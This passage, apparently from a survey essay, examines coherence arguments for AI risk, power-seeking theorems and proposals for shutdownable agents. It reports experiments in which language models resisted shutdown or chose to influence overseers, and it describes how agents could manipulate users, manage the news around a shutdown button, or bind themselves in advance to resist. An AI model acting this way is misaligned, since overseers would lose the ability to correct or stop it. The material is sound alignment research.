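Even a system that avoided every sure loss might not maximize expected utility, because an agent can violate continuity without suffering a sure loss. Bales is more favorable to completeness, which Thornley attacks. He suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how advanced AI will behave, but he does not defend this in detail. He also points to formal models of agents that drop both continuity and completeness, which a modeler could use instead of expected utility.

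He objects to the last claim because a modeler can choose the utilities freely, so any behavior fits, as with Shah's construction. Limiting the utility function is not enough if the modeler can still choose the probabilities freely. A chess robot that leaves its off switch alone may not care about playing, or it may care a great deal and believe the switch does nothing.

Bales suggests two ways to limit the utility functions under consideration. Researchers could study current training methods, if future systems will be trained with methods derived from them, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. Riley Harris, who summarized the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, asks whether all the predictions would then come from these added assumptions and none from the utility framework.

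Bales recommends keeping expected utility as one model among several. Informal ideas about goals can help to predict what a system will pursue, and game theory can help when the system interacts with people or other systems. He also mentions predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science that resembles the second model in Levine's survey. He expects all of these models to be simplifications and some to be misleading. This approach is less satisfying than a theorem for someone who has to predict a particular system, but it relies less on the axioms.

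### The cost of exact maximization

Suppose a program must accept or reject each of 60 projects. If their values are independent, it can judge each project separately, but if the projects interact, it must choose among 2⁶⁰ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take more than 36 years. Faster methods exist for many problems like this, but no known method is fast for all of them. The same difficulty applies to a program that only acts *as if* it maximized because, as Bales explains, a machine that always chose the best combination would have had to solve the problem somehow.

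Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2022 result by Camara that an agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. In those harder cases, the agent must either approximate its utility function and violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and give up even approximate success as measured by its original utility function.

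The program with 60 projects can take the second course by judging each project as if the others did not exist. Its choices maximize the sum of the projects' separate values, so they are perfectly coherent. But it may fund three projects that do the same job. A rougher program that looks for overlaps would sometimes choose inconsistently and still get better results, so developers who select for results would keep it. This is a serious problem for step 2, which assumes that more competent systems are also more coherent.

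The same paper argues that expected utility is a poor target for designers, partly because it does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. An assistant with complete preferences could also push people toward one career or form of society before they have formed a preference themselves.

Coherence across many tasks creates a further danger. Suppose designers reward an assistant for how well it carries out its current instruction, and it learns to maximize its total reward. It earns 1 point for sorting a list and an average of 0.2 for attempting a proof. The assistant behaves like a useful tool within each task, but it earns more over a whole day if it persuades its user to ask for sorted lists instead of proofs.

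Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer systems that are coherent within a task but either indifferent about which task they get or without any ranking of tasks. Many programs, including theorem provers and robot vacuum cleaners, are already like this because they have no representation of the world beyond their task. This is harder to preserve in a general assistant that understands its own situation. One way is to give the assistant preferential gaps between tasks, which is closely related to the shutdown proposals in the next section. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

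### Rewards that punish risk

Arguments from training often assume that developers reward systems only for results. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) describes a system for which this would be false, because it has absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of good can outweigh. Since almost any act carries some risk of killing someone, the system calculates how much it expects to violate its duties and rounds the result, so that tiny risks count as zero. It then chooses by expected value.

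Ronnie, who has such a duty, is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill her but save many other people. Otherwise, firing would only frighten her.

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie fires | Amber dies | Amber is frightened |
| Ronnie doesn't fire | Many people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie would have a duty not to fire if he knew the chamber was loaded, and no reason to fire if he knew it was empty. But when he doesn't know, he treats a 1% risk as zero and fires because of the lives he might save. This pattern violates the independence axiom.

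It also exposes Ronnie to a money pump like the one for Allais's gambles. Suppose someone is about to show him the chamber but will refrain for a penny. Ronnie knows that he won't fire if he looks, whatever he sees, so he pays to stay ignorant. He could have had the same chances for free by looking and firing anyway. Barrington replies that Ronnie is no worse off by his own standards, because Ronnie does not judge acts only by their outcomes. Similarly, an absolutist who passes up a better outcome to keep a duty loses nothing by his own standards.

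The reply about training is stronger. Suppose a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system that prescribes the drug if the patient recovers, and punishes the system severely if the patient dies. Barrington proposes punishing the system *even when the patient recovers*, because the risk was too high. A system trained this way gains no reward by abandoning its duty, so the training does not push it toward maximizing expected value.

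Barrington also suggests dividing the system in two. One part tries to maximize reward but can act only through a second part, which blocks any act that is too risky. The first part then learns not to propose such acts.

These designs show that training need not teach a system to maximize the expected value of cures and deaths, but the system could still have a utility function. If "prescribed the drug at a 50% risk" is part of the outcome, a system that maximizes its average reward satisfies the axioms over these finer outcomes. The proposal also doesn't remove competitive pressure, since a rival company whose system has no such duty might earn more wherever the duty is costly. And as Barrington admits, a capable system will also have a motive to find loopholes in its duties, so designers must specify them precisely.

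### Would a coherent system seek power?

Suppose training and competition do produce a system that maximizes expected utility. To conclude that it will resist shutdown and gather resources, alignment writers also need a claim about which utility functions it is likely to have. One approach is to count them.

Suppose a robot can turn left, into a room that offers only outcome D, or right, into a room where it can choose A, B or C. It turns right unless D is its favorite. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and D comes first in only 6. Swapping D with A, B or C in any of these 6 gives three rankings that send the robot right.

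In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues used this kind of symmetry to show that, in certain environments, most reward functions give an agent a reason to seek power. Turner also applied the idea to preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms. These preferences correspond to utility functions, so swapping outcomes works on them in the same way. An agent's coherence can then be some evidence that it will keep its options open.

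The evidence disappears if outcomes are complete histories. Suppose the left-hand room switches the robot off, but an outcome records every button the robot presses afterward, including those that no longer do anything. Left and right then lead to equally many outcomes, so counting outcomes favors neither.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers theorems like Turner's too specialized. Turner and colleagues assume an agent that moves forever among a finite number of states and maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney allows any decision problem with a finite number of steps and any utility function over at least three final outcomes. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting this.

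To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he supposes that its utility function is drawn at random. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely a function is, and no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability. The agent almost certainly cares about something, so functions that rank all outcomes equally have probability zero.

He measures power by the lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about from its position. The table compares two positions, P and Q.

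| P gives more power than Q in the sense that… | Would a random agent choose P? |
|---|---|
| P offers every lottery that Q offers, and more | More likely than not |
| P extends Q's lotteries in every direction | Yes, with probability 1 |
| P offers more than Q once we relabel Q's outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| P extends a relabeled version of Q in every direction | More likely than not |

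For example, suppose P offers a choice between A and B, while Q offers only B. If A is better, the agent chooses P. If B is better, it is indifferent and picks at random. If A and B are equally likely to be better and never tie, it chooses P three times in four.

The second row gives the strongest result. If Q's lotteries lie wholly inside P's, P always offers a lottery with slightly more probability on an outcome the agent likes better. This also applies to an agent with incomplete preferences if it prefers X to Y, because it can use P to move some probability from Y to X.

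Survival fits this framework fairly well. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it is left with a single lottery. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving keeps that lottery available and may add others. The same goes for free information, which an agent can always ignore. (Ronnie pays to avoid information, but he is not an expected utility maximizer, so the result does not cover him.) In practice, survival and information usually require giving something up, and one option rarely includes everything another offers.

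The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more skeptical in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He also considers agents with random desires and finds that they lean toward leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and having more choices later, but he thinks this gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count seeking power among the goals that most agents share. Gallow warns that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and calling it useful tells us nothing new. The philosopher David Thorstad argued the same year that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what they are supposed to.

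Tarsney concedes part of this. He proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. With three outcomes, the proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets an even chance of the remaining two. In the second, it picks a favorite, which it gets with probability 3/5, and each of the others has probability 1/5.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Eliminate one | Favor one |
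|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the agent prefers to eliminate one outcome if the middle outcome has a utility above 1/3. Otherwise it prefers to favor one. Whether most agents prefer to eliminate an outcome therefore depends on how their goals arise, and ignorance about their goals does not settle that.

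The results predict more when an agent has a realistic chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximizer values this at least as highly as any other position. If an agent's worst outcome has a utility of 0, its best 1, and its present prospects 0.5, it would trade those prospects for a gamble between absolute power and the worst outcome, as long as the risk of the worst outcome was below 50%. If its present prospects had a utility of 0.95, the risk would have to be below 5%. An agent with many strong rivals may have no such opportunity, and seeking power may require it to give up other things it wants.

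All these results treat goals as random, but developers do not choose goals at random. The robot that wants to be off by midnight is a possible expected utility maximizer, and someone could try to build it. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw. He also notes that power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If each friend in a group ordering pizza would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one friend can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others cannot prevent it.

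## Shutdown proposals that give up an axiom

A machine with complete preferences will usually prefer either staying on or being switched off, which gives it a reason to interfere with its off switch. Thornley proposes to remove that reason by training machines to have preferential gaps, which violate completeness. A proposal from December 2025 gives up continuity as well.

### The button as a decision problem

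The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if the button stays unpressed and 4 if someone presses it, and tampering with the button carries no utility penalty.

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
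|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 7 |
| Blocks the button | 10% | 9.4 |
| Presses the button itself | 90% | 4.6 |

An agent that assigns utility 10 to continuing its work and 4 to being shut down blocks the shutdown button. If we swap the two values, it presses the button itself and does no useful work. It has no reason to interfere only when the values are exactly equal, and a slight improvement to either outcome breaks the tie.

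Thornley proved a general version of this result in 2024, and Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The theorem covers agents that have transitive preferences, reason backward from their later choices and do not intrinsically care whether anyone has tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley also argued that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. This step assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

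The shutdown problem goes back to *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues. Its requirements go beyond shutdown. A *corrigible* agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the agent changes. Soares and colleagues assumed an agent with complete preferences, and none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

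Their coauthor Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In the example, a bonus of 6 for a press would do this. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. It may also try to "manage the news". Suppose its prospects with the button unpressed are worth 0 after bad news and 20 after good news, which averages 10, and the bonus makes a press worth 10 in either case. If the agent can arrange for a press only after bad news, it raises its average to 15.

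### Gaps between lives of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory's length is the time the agent runs before shutdown. The agent ranks trajectories of the same length but has no preference between those of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

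Take an agent that earns money for its user and has one short trajectory and two long ones.

| Trajectory | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | $5 | off |
| Long | $5 | $3 |
| Long+ | $5 | $4 |

The agent always chooses Long+ over Long. Its choice between Short and Long varies, and still varies when Long+ replaces Long. These choices follow the same pattern as those between the egg and the album, so no single utility function fits them. But $60 was enough to settle the choice between the egg and the album, whereas no amount of money on day 2 would make this agent reliably choose the longer life.

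A set of utility functions can represent these preferences. Each function counts the dollars and adds a bonus k to every long trajectory, and the set contains one function for every real number k. All of them rank Long+ above Long. The function with k = 0 ranks both above Short, and the one with k = −10 ranks both below it.

Thornley disputes the objection that an agent that varies its choices would probably resist shutdown half the time. He argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between options that fix how long it will run, because every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. His example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips.

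| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| Late shutdown | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. Thornley argues in steps that a POST agent would not.

1. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths.
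2. A competent agent does not pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between. Someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavor a wheel picks will not bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.
3. So the agent does not pay to change its chances of early and late shutdown. If one option is better at some length and no worse at any other, it takes that option. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.
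4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals, so resisting is worse at some length and better at none.

Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips in both rows of the table, 1 instead of 0 and 3 instead of 2. Step 4 has exceptions. For example, the agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

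Step 2 is a stronger requirement than it seems. Under the set of utility functions above, resisting has an expected utility of 1.8 + 0.9k and allowing has 1.2 + 0.1k. Resisting wins when k = 0 and allowing wins when k = −10, so an agent with this set would have a preferential gap between the two and might resist. Neutrality requires a firm preference for allowing. Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate independence as well as completeness.

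His proof also shows how a neutral agent could manage the news. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of bad news, in which case it runs for two days and earns $1 in total. After good news, it faces this choice:

| | Off after one day | Runs for two days |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80% chance, $1 | 20% chance, $6 |
| Resist | 20% chance, $1 | 80% chance, $5 |

After good news, the agent allows shutdown, because the one-day earnings are equal and a two-day life is worth $6 if it allows shutdown and $5 if it resists. Before the news, it must also count the bad case, which adds a 50% chance of a two-day life worth $1. Its two-day lives are then worth an average of (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or $1.83, if it plans to allow shutdown, and (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or $2.78, if it plans to resist. It therefore prefers to resist, although the only change was to mix both options with the same third lottery.

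Thornley replies that the agent can carry out this plan only if it can bind itself in advance, for instance by building a robot that will resist on its behalf. Otherwise it will allow shutdown once the news arrives. Binding itself uses resources, and the agent will not spend more to hide what it is doing, so people can watch for it. This is reassuring for an agent that works alone but less so for one that routinely writes and launches other programs.

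### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents and tried it on simple ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, extended the method to neural networks and a language model. Their agents move around small grids, collecting coins of different values before a time limit. Stepping on a certain square delays the shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier runs, and a coin of value c earns

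λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run's length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect at this length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose there are two lengths and λ = 0.9. If an agent chooses the long run four times in a row, its fifth reward is multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses long again and by about 1.23 if it switches. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

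Cullen and colleagues measured *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. They defined *usefulness* as the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. The table shows the results on grids the agents had not seen, for the standard training algorithms PPO and A2C.

| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
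|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that always split its choices about 79 to 21 would have a neutrality of 0.75. The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choices keep the agents from memorizing the training grids. On those grids, the PPO agents with the ordinary reward did better, at 0.947 against 0.886.

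The team also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the coin problem. In 1,000 new problems, the model trained with the new reward chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, while the model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long one. The team then asked each model whether it would influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In a sample question, doing so raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5 but lowered the number at each length. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer in 91% of 100 questions, and the model trained with the new reward did so in 47%.

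That 47% is weak evidence, because a model that had learned to answer at random would score about the same. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an update posted on LessWrong in June 2026, addresses this by testing two larger models on 500 questions in which influencing shutdown would leave the model worse off at every length.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 |
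| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B: share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer | 53% | 0% |

Both models moved well below one half, so they did not simply become more random. On control questions, Qwen favored influencing shutdown when that was better at every length, as the theory predicts. Llama became reluctant even then, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone instead of learning neutrality. A designer might welcome that reluctance, but it does not follow from the theory. All these models answered multiple-choice questions about points, and they are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Cullen and colleagues leave harder tests, such as agents that operate a computer, to future work.

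### Would the gaps last, and what would they cost?

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps without completing them (see the section on completeness), and Thornley relies on this when he argues that reflection would not lead a POST agent to complete its preferences. Petersen's limits on trammelling also fit POST better than they fit most preferences, since trajectories of different lengths form separate classes, and no payment makes the agent prefer a trajectory in one class to a trajectory in another.

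Further training is a more practical threat. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy that never randomizes earns the highest reward, so ordinary training gives the agent no reason to keep varying its choices. Thornley's method avoids this only because the agent cannot observe which trajectory lengths it chose before. An agent that could read its own logs could alternate between short and long trajectories by rule and collect the reward without lacking a preference between them.

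The agent must also be useful. Thornley shows that, under further conditions, neutrality can be extended so that the agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible lifespan and ignores how likely each lifespan is. It then acts like someone who is certain that nothing he does will affect when he dies, and who would still invest. Suppose the agent will live for either one day or two, and can earn either $1 today or $3 tomorrow. It scores the first option as 1 + 1 = 2 and the second as 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits.

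The neutral agent also takes reckless risks. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn the $100. Stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals, even though its expected earnings fall from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to care about not stealing. This reply is good for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but poor for mistakes that do their damage before the shutdown.

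Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated this comparison with a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay a man who offers to "protect" his car. The driver is mistaken because he would rather pay and keep his windshield than keep his money and lose the windshield. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so its reasoning is sound given its preferences.

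Thorstad's stronger point is that designers want agents to care about such things. He calls the loss a "safety tax" and notes that it has no upper limit, because a neutral agent in a grid chooses the short run half the time however many coins the long run offers. If Thornley is right, real agents would not randomize in this way because they would face uncertain lengths, but the theft example also involves uncertain lengths and the loss is still large. The usefulness scores in the experiments do not measure this loss, because they compare an agent only with others that ran for the same time.

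### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, start from a different model, the *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it does so only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants.

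In the proposal by Benavoli and colleagues, the human's preferences may be incomplete, rather than the robot's. Companies train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, and a person who cannot compare them must still pick one. She may pick differently the next time, and the robot will conclude that she is unreliable and have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to learn from preferences that may be incomplete, which does not require the robot to be neutral about how long it runs.

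For shutdown, the proposal adds the human's instruction to each of the robot's options. If the robot's utility is the value of the task plus a separate value for shutting down, its reason to shut down, or not to, is the same whether or not the human has asked. The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on the instruction. Even then, a finite value is not enough. If obeying is worth 10 and the task is worth 50, the robot ignores the instruction and finishes the task. Raising the 10 only raises how valuable a task must be before the robot disobeys.

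Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares options by whether they respect the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of task value can compensate for evading shutdown. This ranking violates continuity, because no gamble between obeying with a perfect result and evading shutdown is exactly as good as obeying with a poor result.

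Like Bales's quasi-exploitable agent, a robot that applies the priority to probabilities will sacrifice any amount of work to shrink an already tiny risk of missing a shutdown instruction. Designers could instead apply the priority only to deliberate evasion, but they would have to define evasion, which is close to the difficulty Thornley hoped to avoid. He favors POST partly because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences, while the length of a run is easy to observe. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data.

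### Was the difficulty ever established?

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify the worry or the alignment tax. He asks whether it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that Thornley's theorem does not answer this because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to.

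A request to shut down changes the agent's situation in two ways. It is evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that expected a utility of 10 from staying on might now expect much less. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, although the theorem assumes it is. Neither change would affect Thornley's paperclip agent. Thorstad replies that someone then has to argue that real agents will care so little about people, and that this does not follow from the claim that they will sometimes fail to do what people want.

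The appeal to evidence has limits. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a human and an AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may avoid shutdown even if they have the same payoffs and the human is rational. For example, an assistant might avoid shutdown because it knows that an alarming action is harmless and that its user cannot see why. Sharing more information can make the AI avoid shutdown more often.

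Thorstad also discusses experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had thirteen language models solve math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the behavior came from unclear instructions.

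That conclusion is reasonable for these experiments, but it doesn't fit well with Benavoli and colleagues' observation that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. Thorstad accepts that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to the step from there to catastrophe, so anyone who needs to be able to stop a faulty agent still has a reason to work on the shutdown problem.
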